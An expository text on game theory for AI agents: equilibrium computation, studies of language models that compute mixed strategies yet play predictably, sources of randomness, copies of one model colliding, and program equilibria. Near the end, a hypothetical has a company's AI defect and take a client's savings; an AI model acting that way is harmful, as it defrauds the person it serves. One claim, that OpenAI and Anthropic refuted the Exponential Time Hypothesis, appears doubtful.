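Stability can sometimes determine which of several consistent predictions will come about. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* gives the example of a newspaper whose forecast affects the chance of a bank run. In this example, forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent are all correct. Near 60 percent, the chance of a run moves by about 1.2 points for each point of the forecast, so retraining moves the forecast away from 60. A newspaper that starts at 59 percent will end up at 10, and one that starts at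 61 will end up at 90. The bank would strongly prefer 10, but squared error does not favor either outcome, since the expected penalty is 0.09 at both.

In a coordination game, players who hold different consistent predictions mismatch and get nothing, like the two players whose oracles disagreed. Experience may not help them. Suppose one starts with heads and the other with tails, and both use fictitious play, repeating their last choice when the counts are tied. In round 2, each switches to what the other just played, so they mismatch again. The counts are now tied, so both repeat their choices in round 3, and then both switch in round 4. This pattern continues forever, so they never match. Yet each player's record approaches half heads and half tails, so each correctly estimates how often the other plays heads. Their beliefs approach the mixed equilibrium, in which they would match half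 the time and get 50 cents a round on average, but they get nothing. Their estimates don't account for the fact that they always switch together. One random choice that produced a match would break the pattern, and they would then match in every later round.

### The cost of finding an equilibrium

Agents must also be able to compute an equilibrium. This is quick in two-player zero-sum games, but in general it is PPAD-complete, even with two players.

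PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, though there may be no fast way to find it. In the standard problem, a huge number of points are joined into lines, and short programs compute the next and previous points for any point. Given the start of one line, the task is to find the end of any line or the start of another. The given line must end somewhere, because the number of points is finite and no line can run back into itself. But if each point has a 100-bit label, the line could pass through as many as 2¹⁰⁰ points first. "PPAD-complete" means that a fast method for finding equilibria would give a fast method for every problem in the class.

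Nobody has proved that PPAD problems are hard, but Batziou, Hollender and colleagues (2026), in *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail*, list many results showing that a fast method for solving them would break a cryptographic assumption, in some cases one about lattices.

More precise estimates of the computation time need stronger assumptions. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted one of the best known, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT takes time exponential in its number of variables. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) report in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that many of the bounds that depended on it still hold, with slightly smaller exponents, under an older, weaker hypothesis.

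The bounds for equilibria depend on the PPAD version of the refuted hypothesis, which concerns the line problem. *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (2026) discusses two-player games with N actions per player and payoffs from 0 to 1. If each player may be up to ε short of its best response, an exhaustive search takes time of about N raised to the power (log N)/ε². This grows faster than any polynomial in N, but much more slowly than an exponential. The PPAD version provides the evidence that no method is much faster when ε is small and fixed. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (2026) states this version with an allowance for logarithmic factors in the exponent. The October algorithms save only about that much on 3-SAT, so they do not appear to refute it.

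The existing fast methods are crude. *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026) presents one that leaves each player's payoff at most about 0.31 below what its best response would earn. In matching pennies with a one-dollar prize, Mismatcher could play heads 80 percent of the time while Matcher still chose evenly, and the result would be within that tolerance.

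Biggar and colleagues suspect that the difficulty of computing an equilibrium also explains why learning rules fail to converge. They conjecture that if a rule with quickly calculated steps reached equilibrium in every game, all PPAD problems would be easy, even if the rule needed an enormous number of steps. They prove this for the family of rules that head straight for a chosen equilibrium.

Correlated equilibria are much cheaper. Linear inequalities define them, so a computer can find one quickly from a table of the game's payoffs.

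## What an opponent gains when an AI agent fails to randomize

An agent that has found its equilibrium odds still has to pick one action at a time, and an opponent who can guess the pick will profit. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, language models often worked out the right odds and then took the same action nearly every time, even though they choose each word of a reply partly by chance.

### Measuring exploitability

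The exploitability of a strategy is how much an opponent who knows it can gain over the opponent's equilibrium payoff. Let U(t, s) be the opponent's expected payoff from playing t against an agent that plays s, and let V be its payoff in equilibrium. Then

exploitability of s = max U(t, s) − V,

where the maximum is over every strategy t that the opponent could use.

In the asymmetric version of matching pennies, Row plays Top half the time in equilibrium, and Column earns 1.5u on average, where u is the base prize. If Row plays Top 95 percent of the time, Column can earn an average of 1.95u by always playing Right. The exploitability is then 0.45u, or 30 percent of Column's equilibrium payoff.

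Column doesn't need to know Row's odds in advance. If it watches Row play once and assumes Row will do the same again, it expects 1.905u, which is 90 percent of the possible gain.

The game isn't zero-sum, so Row can lose more than Column gains. With a base prize of $10 and a large prize of $80, a Row player who chooses Top 95 percent of the time gets $10.50 a game against this opponent, down from $18.75 in equilibrium, while Column gains only $4.50.

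Row can also exploit Column, and can gain much more when Column plays Left too often than when it plays Left too rarely. With the same prizes, Column should play Left one time in eight. If it never plays Left, Row can earn $20 by playing Bottom, only $1.25 more than in equilibrium. If it plays Left half the time, Row can earn an average of $45 by playing Top.

### Six models in asymmetric matching pennies

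In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Joshua Foster (not the Dean Foster who wrote with Hart, Vohra and Young) had six language models play this game. Three were open-weight models with about 30 billion parameters each: Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. The others were commercial models: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The commercial models, which Foster calls "frontier" models, are smaller and cheaper than their makers' best, and the strongest models may behave differently.

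Each model played both roles, with the large prize set at 2, 4 or 8 times the base prize. The prompt listed both players' earnings for every outcome and described a single game against "another participant". It did not mention equilibrium or randomizing. Each decision took place in a new conversation. Foster collected 1,440 replies per role and multiplier from each open-weight model and 360 from each commercial one. In a second set of runs, the models could also call a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1.

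The first four columns of results below are for a multiplier of 8, with the models reasoning before they answered. The opponent's gain is an average over both roles and all versions of the game, as a percentage of its equilibrium payoff.

| Model | Top as Row, no tool | Top as Row, with tool | Left as Column, no tool | Left as Column, with tool | Opponent's gain, no tool | Opponent's gain, with tool |
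|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 95.0% | 55.0% | 16.7% | 10.6% | 25.8% | −1.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 97.5% | 58.3% | 23.1% | 15.6% | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.9% | 78.1% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 15.9% | 6.6% |
| Gemma 4 | 99.7% | 99.0% | 14.7% | 9.0% | 24.1% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3.8 | 99.4% | 73.7% | 1.6% | 8.5% | 21.5% | 3.9% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 96.9% | 52.8% | 46.9% | 30.6% | 56.2% | 13.7% |
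| Equilibrium | 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |

When playing Row without the tool, every model chose Top in 95 to 99.7 percent of its replies, close to the 96 percent of people who did so in Goeree and Holt's experiment. Nemotron was the most exploitable, mostly because it played Left far too often as Column, the mistake an opponent gains most from.

The models failed to randomize even though they generally understood the game theory. Foster read 68 replies in full. Gemma and Qwen worked out the equilibrium correctly in every sampled reply, and Haiku did in most, but they then chose a single action anyway. In one reply, Gemma noted that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, then wrote "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top.

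In equilibrium both actions have the same expected payoff, so a model that has to give one answer must choose on some other basis. When Gemma and Haiku played Column, they chose Right in some replies because it had the larger equilibrium probability, and Left in others because it gave the two players a higher combined payoff. As a result, they played Left about 15 and 17 percent of the time, fairly close to the equilibrium of 12.5 percent. But this seems to be a coincidence, since they played Left only slightly more often at a multiplier of 4, where the equilibrium is 25 percent.

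Gemini's predictions contradicted each other. As Row, it usually predicted that Column would play Left often enough to make Top worthwhile. As Column, it predicted that Row would try for the large prize, and always played Right. If two copies played each other with a base prize of $10 and a large prize of $80, Row would earn about $10.11 a game instead of $18.75, because it would mispredict its copy's move.

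Gemini was the only exception to near-certain play as Row, choosing Top just 64 percent of the time at a multiplier of 4. It named Goeree or Holt in 42 percent of its replies to one version of that game, so it may have been reacting to what it knew about their experiment.

### How predictable play can look mixed

When the large prize is twice the base prize, the payoffs favor neither action, so both players should mix evenly. In this version, Gemma as Row chose whichever action the prompt listed first in all 1,440 replies. Foster had listed each action first in half of the prompts, so Gemma chose Top exactly 50 percent of the time, which matches the equilibrium rate. The other five models also chose the first-listed action at least 96 percent of the time.

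An opponent who has seen Gemma's prompt can predict every one of these choices and earn 2u instead of 1.5u, but to an opponent who doesn't know the order of the actions, the choices look like fair coin flips and can't be exploited. Because overall frequencies don't show this difference, Foster calculated the gains in the table separately for each prompt.

The open-weight models looked less rigid when they answered without reasoning, but much of the variation came from the letters Foster used to name the actions. Nemotron chose an action 48 percentage points more often when it was named Z than when it was named W. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, pushed the models toward a fifty-fifty split, which is correct for Row but wrong for Column whenever the multiplier is above 2.

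### Following odds that someone else has chosen

A model might play badly because it picks the wrong probabilities or because it can't randomize according to the right ones. To separate these causes, Foster gave the models a task with no opponent and no prizes, in which they had to choose a letter with a stated probability, such as 1/3 or 9/10.

When told to choose between two letters with unequal probabilities, Gemma, Qwen, Haiku and Gemini chose the more likely letter every time. Luna chose the less likely letter in 6 of 960 replies, but following the instructions would have produced about 166. An opponent who knows the intended odds can therefore predict such a model nearly perfectly, even if those odds are the equilibrium ones. Reasoning made Qwen worse at following the stated probabilities, increasing its average error from 9 to 18 percentage points.

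In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) had found the same pattern in eight earlier models. When they asked for a "1" 49 percent of the time and a "0" otherwise, the models nearly always answered "0". As the requested probability passed 50 percent, the answers jumped from almost all "0" to almost all "1". This is the same threshold response, even though the models were explicitly told to randomize. Raising the temperature to its maximum made essentially no difference for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

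The jump also overrode strong preferences for particular words. With even odds, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose "sun" over "moon" 98 percent of the time, averaged over both orders of the words. When Yang and Zhang listed "sun" first but lowered its probability to 49 percent, the model never chose it.

Models also fail to randomize in tasks other than coin flips. In a genetics task, Yang and Zhang asked five models to assign an ambiguous fragment of RNA to one of two genes so that the overall results would reflect how active each gene was. The models correctly concluded that they should choose the first gene 40 percent of the time, but then almost never chose it. When Yang and Zhang presented a game like matching pennies as a business decision, the models were much less likely to consider the equilibrium. Instead they tried to guess what the opponent expected them to do, and their choices became erratic.

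The same gap appears in rock-paper-scissors. Guo, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Randomness*, tested 20 models. The models correctly stated that each action should have probability one third but did not play that way. When the researchers replaced the action names with meaningless labels, they still found strong preferences for certain positions. OpenAI's o1 favored the first option and DeepSeek-V3 the middle one. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) used a matching-pennies prompt that gave the models the fifty-fifty equilibrium, but according to Foster they still settled into playing the same action nearly every time.

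Training may be part of the cause. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) compared models trained to follow instructions with their base models. In every model family, the instruction-tuned version was worse at sampling, and the gap widened with each further stage of this training. Yang and Zhang suspect that rewarding models for answering questions with one correct answer teaches them to avoid randomness. Jang and colleagues' results fit that explanation but don't prove it.

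### Showing a model its past choices

A model with no memory of earlier conversations can't detect that it always gives the same answer, so Foster also had each model make ten decisions in a row with a record of its earlier decisions. In this setup, when the stated odds were one half, five of the six models chose each letter about equally often.

But they did this by alternating, switching letters in 80 to 99 percent of consecutive decisions. An opponent who expected the opposite of the last choice would usually be right. All 48 of Gemma's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, whereas ten tosses of a fair coin would split evenly in only about 12 of 48 sequences. As with fictitious play, the totals match the odds, but the next choice is easy to predict.

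Yang and Zhang saw a similar correction when they asked for several answers in one reply. The first answer was as one-sided as before, and later answers compensated for it. When asked for ten answers, each with a 15 percent chance of being "1", most models gave exactly one "1" almost every time. Random draws would often produce none, two or three.

### What people do

People also find it hard to randomize. In the studies that Foster reviews, people in laboratory games often come close to equilibrium as a group, but individuals depart from it. Professional tennis players and soccer penalty takers, who face such choices repeatedly and for high stakes, come closer to equilibrium. People choosing between a likelier and a less likely option tend to pick each about as often as it is correct, whereas the models nearly always pick the likelier one.

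### Giving models a source of randomness

The random-number tool cut the models' average errors on the task with stated odds from between 15 and 19 percentage points to between 1 and 3, about what chance alone would produce. The models usually followed the correct procedure, choosing the named letter if the random number was below that letter's stated probability.

In the game, the models chose whether to use the tool, and their choice depended on their own prizes. Gemma drew a number in 98 percent of its decisions when the large prize was twice the base prize (a multiplier of 2), but in only 7 percent at higher multipliers, where Top looked attractive. Gemini always drew one at a multiplier of 2, but only 38 percent of the time at 8. Haiku used the tool nearly every time and came close to equilibrium. Nemotron also used it in most decisions but often had the wrong odds. As Column, it played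 Left 31 percent of the time when it should have played it 12.5 percent.

Foster measured how much an opponent could gain after seeing only a few choices. For each prompt, he used half of the replies to pick the opponent's best action and the other half to calculate what that action would earn. Each half contained 5 replies for a commercial model and 20 for an open-weight one. Without the tool, the opponent gained 16 to 56 percent. With it, the opponent gained 4 to 14 percent against Gemini and the three open-weight models, but its gains against Haiku and Luna were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

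Haiku and Luna may still be exploitable. Five observations reveal little about a small bias, and the data are consistent with a gain of up to 18.5 percent for an opponent who knew Luna's exact odds for every prompt. Foster also calculated these gains from recorded replies, so they don't show how well an opponent would learn during actual play.

*Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (Yang, 2025) made randomizing even easier. In the paper's game, each player has seven horses with speeds from 1 to 7 and races one per round, using each horse once. The faster horse wins a point, and a tie splits it. Picking at random from the remaining horses is an equilibrium. Before every round, the system privately offered each player a randomly drawn horse, so a model could randomize just by accepting the offer.

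Of the five models Yang tested, the weaker ones mostly kept to their own plans. The stronger ones accepted the random horse mainly when told in the prompt that random play was the equilibrium. Even then, they stopped playing randomly against weaker opponents so they could exploit those opponents' patterns. This can be sensible, since random play doesn't take advantage of a predictable opponent, but it makes the stronger model exploitable too.

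A model can also produce its own randomness. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) asked models to write a random string of characters and then calculate their choice from it. To choose between heads and tails, for example, a model can add up the characters' numerical codes and play heads if the sum is even.

This works because the biases of individual characters largely cancel out. Suppose each character independently has a 70 percent chance of an odd code. The sum is then odd 70 percent of the time with one character, 42 percent with two, 53.2 percent with three, and 49.995 percent with ten. The characters a model writes are not independent, but Misaki and Akiba prove that a more elaborate calculation also works when each character depends on the earlier ones, as long as none is too predictable.

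In tests of the method, two models that reason at length, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, came close to the accuracy of an ordinary random-number generator. In rock-paper-scissors against ten programs built to exploit patterns, a model using the method roughly broke even over matches of 100 rounds, even though the programs could see both players' past moves. It did worse when the prompt only told it to choose at random. However, models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters often get the method's arithmetic wrong, and some models use only the first character, which brings the bias back.

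Another solution is to have a program set the odds instead of the model. In *Game of Thoughts*, Kempinski, Gemp and colleagues (2025) had a program repeatedly ask an older model, Llama-2-70B, for good replies to earlier strategies, test the replies in simulated games, and calculate from the results how often to use each one. This produced strategies that were harder to exploit than those the model gave when asked directly. When the right odds are already known, Foster recommends a simpler method, giving the model those odds and a random-number tool.

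### Copies of the same model

If many people use the same model, an opponent who learns to exploit one copy can exploit the others. The opponent might not even need to observe them, since anyone with access to the model could give it the same prompt and expect nearly the same answer. In Foster's game with a multiplier of 8 and no tool, when a model played Row, two of its replies to the same prompt gave the same action in 90 to 99 percent of cases.

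Copies can also harm each other without any outside opponent. Suppose two copies of a deterministic program each win a dollar if they choose different actions. If their inputs are identical, they choose the same action and both get nothing. Playing again doesn't help, because both copies see the same result after each round and so make the same choice in the next. More intelligence doesn't help either, because any reason one copy finds for switching occurs to the other at the same time.

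To separate, the copies need something that differs between them. Different names or roles would work if they had a rule for using them, such as "the first player chooses heads". Otherwise they need private randomness. If each copy chooses action i with probability pᵢ, they match with probability

p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ².

The chance that two copies choose the same action is smallest, at 1/n, when all n actions are equally likely. Two copies choosing between heads and tails will therefore still match half the time, even if each flips a fair coin, but copies choosing among 100 equally likely actions will match only 1 percent of the time.

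*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 16 models and 301 people. It asked 12 open questions, such as "name any city in the world", and compared how often two people, or two copies of a model, gave the same answer.

| Instruction | Copies of a model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 58% | 14% |
| Match the other's answer | 72% | 31% |
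| Differ from the other's answer | 27% | 4% |

The models are much better than people at matching but much worse at differing. Two copies would match 27 percent of the time if each gave one particular answer about half the time and their other answers never matched. That rate is an average, and individual models vary widely. When they were supposed to differ, copies of Gemma 3 27B gave the same answer 93 percent of the time, while copies of DeepSeek-R1 did so 11 percent of the time. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

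As in matching pennies, the models generally understood the problem. In their written reasoning, they often concluded that they should pick something obscure, but this doesn't help if the other copy reaches the same obscure answer. Telling them they faced an exact copy made them discuss randomizing more often but lowered their match rate by only 2 percentage points. Raising the temperature helped somewhat, but also made the models worse at matching when they were supposed to match.

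Having a model list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random worked better. Two copies matched 12 percent of the time when both did this, but only 4 percent of the time, the same rate as people, when one did it and the other answered as before. Pairing different models without any special instructions also lowered the match rate, to 8 percent.

### A stronger model in a crowd

In larger groups, the benefit of a better model can disappear when its copies reason alike. *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) tested this in a small pilot of the minority game. In each round, 11 agents choose side A or B, and those on the less crowded side gain 1 point while the others lose 1. The agents received the last three winning sides and their own recent choices and scores. Some ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest on the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

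If the weaker agents lean predictably toward one side, a single stronger agent can gain by choosing the other. But if many stronger agents do this, they become the majority and lose, which Chong and colleagues call herding. The alternative is sharing, in which some of the stronger agents choose the weaker agents' preferred side so that the rest can win. The table shows how many more points per round the Pro agents earned than the Flash-Lite agents, and what each theory predicts for a group of 11.

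| Number of Pro agents | Pro's advantage | Predicted if they herd | Predicted if they share | Advantage with private random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.11 | +0.10 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| 2 | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.23 | −0.04 |
| 3 | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.21 | +0.03 |
| 6 | −0.33 | −0.30 | +0.36 | −0.24 |

The results are consistent with herding. A lone Pro agent did slightly better than the others, but when six of the 11 agents used Pro, they did clearly worse than the rest. When all 11 used Pro, each lost 0.40 points a round, compared with 0.26 when all used Flash-Lite. Agents tossing fair coins would lose about 0.25 each, so the all-Pro group did worse than chance.

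The pilot is too small to establish much more than this. It used one pair of models and one prompt, with one to three runs per setting. The lone agent's advantage of 0.11 has a standard error of 0.13, so it could easily be zero. The loss with six agents is more convincing, but it doesn't show that Pro was predicting the other agents. Six of 11 agents form a majority whenever they all choose the same side, and Chong and colleagues calculate that the six would have lost nearly as much by following a shared rule that ignored the other five.

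Giving every agent a private random number made the Pro agents' choices less alike when there were two or six of them, but not when there were three. It did not restore their advantage, and the lone Pro agent lost its apparent edge. The smaller loss with six agents comes from a single run.

Chong and colleagues' theory suggests one reason, which is that the amount of randomizing has to depend on how many other agents use the same model. Let f be the share of stronger agents, q the probability that each plays against the crowd's lean, and 1/2 + ε the probability that a weaker agent follows that lean. In a large group, the stronger agents avoid becoming the majority only if each replaces its choice with a coin toss more often than

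1 − 2ε(1 − f) / ((2q − 1)f).

With the pilot's estimates of 0.737 for q and 0.039 for ε, this is about 86 percent of the time at a share of 6/11. A lone agent, by contrast, gains nothing from tossing coins and gives up its edge. The Pro agents' choices fit the rule "play A if the number is below one half" in 58 percent of cases, against 50 percent by chance. This suggests that they let the number decide only about one time in six, far below 86 percent.

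## What agents can safely reveal to each other

A random draw protects an agent only while its opponents can't see the draw. But agents often have reasons to be open about other things, because their owners may want to audit them and other agents may refuse to deal with programs they can't read. How much this openness harms an agent depends on what it reveals and on the game.

### Odds, draws, seeds and code

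Suppose the loser in matching pennies pays the winner a dollar, so both players average zero in equilibrium. Matcher tosses a fair coin every round. It could reveal the odds, the result of a toss before Mismatcher moves, or its whole code. If it uses a random-number routine, it could also reveal the seed, the starting value from which the routine calculates every toss.

| What Mismatcher learns | What it can predict | Matcher's average loss per round |
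|---|---|---|
| The odds | Nothing beyond fifty-fifty | $0 |
| The draw, in a fraction q of rounds | Matcher's action in those rounds | q dollars |
| The code, but not the seed | Nothing beyond fifty-fifty, if the seed is hard to guess | $0 |
| The code and the seed | Every action | $1 |

Matcher loses nothing by publishing its equilibrium odds, because Mismatcher wins half the time whatever it does. Any other odds are unsafe to publish. If Matcher published a 60 percent chance of heads, Mismatcher could always play tails and win an average of 20 cents a round. Even with equilibrium odds, Mismatcher is certain to win any round in which the draw leaks. It still breaks even in the others, so a leak in one round out of twenty costs Matcher an average of 5 cents a round.

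*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes learning an agent's odds from learning its action. In its example, a robot uses an internal random-number generator to play rock-paper-scissors. An opponent who learns only the robot's odds gains nothing, but one who can also predict the generator wins every game. The robot's owner could instead choose at random among three robots that always play rock, paper and scissors respectively. The overall odds are the same, but anyone who analyzes the chosen robot learns its action, so the random choice has to happen after the opponent's last chance to inspect the robot.

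Cooper and colleagues represent a randomizing program as deterministic code that takes a list of random numbers as input. The code can be public, but an opponent who also has the list can run it and get the same action. A leaked seed reveals the whole list, so it is worse than a leaked draw, which exposes only one round.

### How long a secret seed lasts

Most programs get their random numbers from a seed, so their safety depends on how hard the seed is to recover. Suppose Matcher's seed has 32 bits, giving about 4.3 billion possible seeds. Each choice that Mismatcher observes rules out about half of the wrong ones. After 40 rounds, the chance that any wrong seed still fits the record is less than 1 in 200. An ordinary computer can test every seed against the record, and Mismatcher can then predict Matcher's choices and win every round.

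A 256-bit seed has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, far too many to try. But a long seed is not enough if an opponent can predict the generator's output without searching for the seed. An opponent who has seen enough output from the Mersenne Twister, Python's default generator, can recover its very large internal state by solving linear equations.

Cryptographers therefore use pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random seed into a long sequence that no opponent with realistic computing power can tell from coin tosses. If Mismatcher could win noticeably more than half its rounds against such a sequence, its method would distinguish the sequence from coin tosses. Nobody has proved that secure generators exist. A proof would also show that P differs from NP, which means that some problems with easily checked solutions are hard to solve.

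A secret seed gives better protection than a public rule based on a late digit of pi, which takes both players equal effort to calculate. Matcher, who has the seed, can compute the next toss almost instantly, while Mismatcher would have to search for the seed. Against an opponent with unlimited computing power, no seed is long enough, and Matcher would need a physical source of randomness.

Hiding the code protects an agent much less than hiding the seed. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner replaced every name in their test programs with a meaningless string, their best model's accuracy at predicting the programs' behavior fell only from 88 to 84 percent.

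### Outside zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game, an agent that randomizes with equilibrium odds can safely publish them. An opponent can hurt the agent only by raising its own payoff, and it can't raise that payoff above the equilibrium level against those odds. In other games, publishing the odds can be risky or very profitable.

The asymmetric version of matching pennies, with a base prize of $10 and a large prize of $80, shows both. In equilibrium, Row plays Top half the time and expects $18.75. If Row publishes those odds, Column expects the same payoff from either action, so it could always play Right, which would lower Row's expected payoff to $15.

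Suppose Row announces that it will play Top 49 percent of the time, and Column believes it. Column expects $15.10 from Left and $14.90 from Right, so it always plays Left. Row's average rises to $44.30, and Column also gets slightly more than its equilibrium payoff of $15. Economists call a player in Row's position a Stackelberg leader, because it commits to a strategy first and the other player then responds. Row still has to hide the result of each random draw. If Column saw the results, it would play Right against Top and Left against Bottom, and Row would get only $10.

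The announcement works only if Column has a reason to believe it. Once Column always plays Left, Row could collect $80 every time by always playing Top. Row therefore needs to back up its promise, such as with code that Column can read or a record that Column can check.

### Programs that cooperate by reading each other

Agents in matching pennies benefit from being unpredictable, but in many other games both players gain from being predictable. If the players in such a game can read each other's code, they can make definite predictions that would otherwise fail, and neither has to randomize. Each player can submit a program that reads the other players' programs before it acts. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called a set of such programs, one per player, a program equilibrium if no player could gain by submitting a different one.

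The main example was the program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses payoffs in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets nothing.

Tennenholtz proved that programs of this kind can support any payoffs that the players could reach by choosing their strategies independently, provided that each player gets at least as much as it could guarantee itself if the others tried to minimize its payoff. These payoffs can be very unequal. Suppose one program always cooperates, the other cooperates 60 percent of the time, and each defects if the other player submits a different program. The first player then gets 1.8 on average and the second gets 3.4. The first player has no reason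 to switch programs, because it would then get only 1. This remains true as long as the second player's program cooperates more than one third of the time.

These programs are fragile because they compare text. An extra space in one copy makes both defect, and two programmers who have never spoken are unlikely to write identical code.

### Cooperation by proof

A more robust program looks for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Mihaly Barasz and colleagues published this idea in 2014. Two such programs might seem bound to wait for each other forever, as two programs that simulate each other do, but they cooperate. Oesterheld sets out the reasoning, which for two identical programs goes as follows:

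1. By its code, the program cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates.
2. The opponent is the same program. So it follows from the code that if there is a proof that this program cooperates with its copy, then it does cooperate.
3. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, states that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself.
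4. There is therefore a proof that the program cooperates with its copy. Both programs find it, and both cooperate.

The argument doesn't depend on cooperation being good for the players. If the two programs looked for a proof of defection and defected when they found one, they would both defect. As in the coordination game, more than one prediction can be self-fulfilling, and the programmer selects one by choosing what the program tries to prove first.

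No program can decide in general whether a proof exists, but Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that the method still works if the programs search only for proofs up to a sufficiently large length. Cooper and colleagues point out the harder problem that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network.

### Ending the loop with a little randomness

Running a program is easier than proving things about it. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that cooperates outright with a small probability e. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

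When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another. The chain ends at level n with probability e(1 − e)ⁿ⁻¹, so it has 1/e levels on average. If e is 0.05, the average is 20 levels, counting the original program, but about one chain in twenty has more than 58. The last program in the chain cooperates outright, the one above it copies that move, and so on up the chain. Both players therefore cooperate with certainty, and the randomness affects only how long the calculation takes.

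A program that always defects would get 4 when its opponent cooperates outright, which happens with probability e, and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 3e. When e is 0.05, this is 1.15, far below the 3 it could get by cooperating. Defecting gives a higher average than cooperating only if e is above 2/3. Lowering e to 0.01 cuts the defector's payoff to 1.03 but raises the average chain length to 100 levels. Interviewed by Filan (2026) in *49*, an episode of a podcast on AI safety research, Oesterheld agreed that this back-and-forth is wasteful and suggested that a program could recognize the pattern in its opponent's code and draw the number of levels directly.

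The programs that use proofs also cooperate with those that use simulation. For example, one program cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will too". This is easy to prove against Oesterheld's program, which either cooperates outright or copies its opponent's move. Oesterheld shows that several such designs are compatible, while the program that recognizes only exact copies of itself cooperates with none of them.

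Some programs are a partial exception because they first require proof that their opponent would punish an unconditional defector with at least a chosen probability. When e is 0.05, Oesterheld's program punishes a defector only 95 percent of the time, so it fails any test that requires a higher probability. It also cooperates with programs that would cooperate no matter what, even though defecting against them would earn 4.

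Simulation gets harder with three players. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 0.95, every simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average, so the number of simulations grows exponentially. Cooper and colleagues prevent this by giving all programs the same public list of random numbers. Each program finds its depth by counting the entries before the first one below a threshold e. It then passes shortened lists to the programs it simulates, which puts them at smaller depths, so the process ends. These programs can support any outcome that gives every player strictly more than it could secure alone. Without a shared list, simulation cannot support every outcome that Tennenholtz's programs can. Cooper and colleagues' programs can even punish an opponent for using private random numbers, which are its only protection in matching pennies.

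### Why matching pennies remains unpredictable

None of these methods produces a definite prediction in matching pennies, because Tennenholtz's theorem rules one out. With a dollar at stake, each player can guarantee an average of zero, whatever the other program does, by submitting a program that tosses a private coin. Any definite pair of actions makes one player lose a dollar, so that player would submit the coin-tossing program instead, and the winner's program has no way to punish the switch.

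Proofs don't help either. Suppose each program searches for a proof of the other's action and makes its best reply to the first one it finds. If there were a proof that Mismatcher plays heads, Matcher would find it and play heads. That is a finite calculation, so there would also be a proof that Matcher plays heads, and Mismatcher would find it and play tails. The first proof's conclusion would then be false, which is impossible in a sound system. Both searches therefore fail, and each program takes the default action its code specifies for that case. The programmers have to choose these defaults, so they face the same game of matching pennies.

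Simulation gives the most interesting result. Suppose each program plays heads outright with probability 0.05. Otherwise, Matcher simulates Mismatcher and copies it, while Mismatcher simulates Matcher and does the opposite. If m and n are their probabilities of heads, then

m = 0.05 + 0.95n and n = 0.05 + 0.95(1 − m).

The solution is m = 0.526 and n = 0.501. Matcher plays heads if its chain has one or two levels, tails if it has three or four, heads again at five or six, and so on, so the random length of the chain acts as a coin toss. In the Prisoner's Dilemma every length led to cooperation, but here someone who knows both programs learns only the odds, unless they can also see the random numbers that determine the length. An opponent can gain little from Matcher's slight bias toward heads, because Matcher's odds depend on the program it faces. A program that always played tails in Mismatcher's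 place would lose about 90 cents a round, since Matcher would simulate it and copy its move 95 percent of the time. No replacement for Mismatcher could gain even a tenth of a cent a round as long as the random draws stay private.

In the asymmetric version, only one player needs to randomize if the players can read each other's code. Every pair of fixed actions gives one player less than it could guarantee itself alone. But by Tennenholtz's theorem, the players can agree that Column always plays Left while Row plays Top half the time, which gives Row $45 and Column $15 on average.

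### Paying to look

The programs discussed so far read each other without giving up any payoff. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can give up some payoff to simulate the other and learn its exact action.

In the main example, Alice can let a company's AI manage her savings. If the AI cooperates, she and the company each gain $25,000. If it defects, she loses $100,000 and the company gains $150,000. Without simulation, Alice expects the AI to defect and declines, so both get nothing.

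Suppose she can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI first. If she always simulated it, the company would make the AI cooperate, and she could then save the fee by trusting it blindly. But if she always trusted it, the company would make it defect. Their best responses cycle, as in matching pennies, so both sides have to randomize.

- Alice trusts the AI blindly one time in six and simulates it otherwise. Defecting then earns the company 150,000/6 = $25,000 on average, the same as cooperating.
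- The company makes the AI defect 7 percent of the time. Blind trust then costs Alice an average of 0.07 × 100,000 = $7,000 in thefts, the same as the fee.

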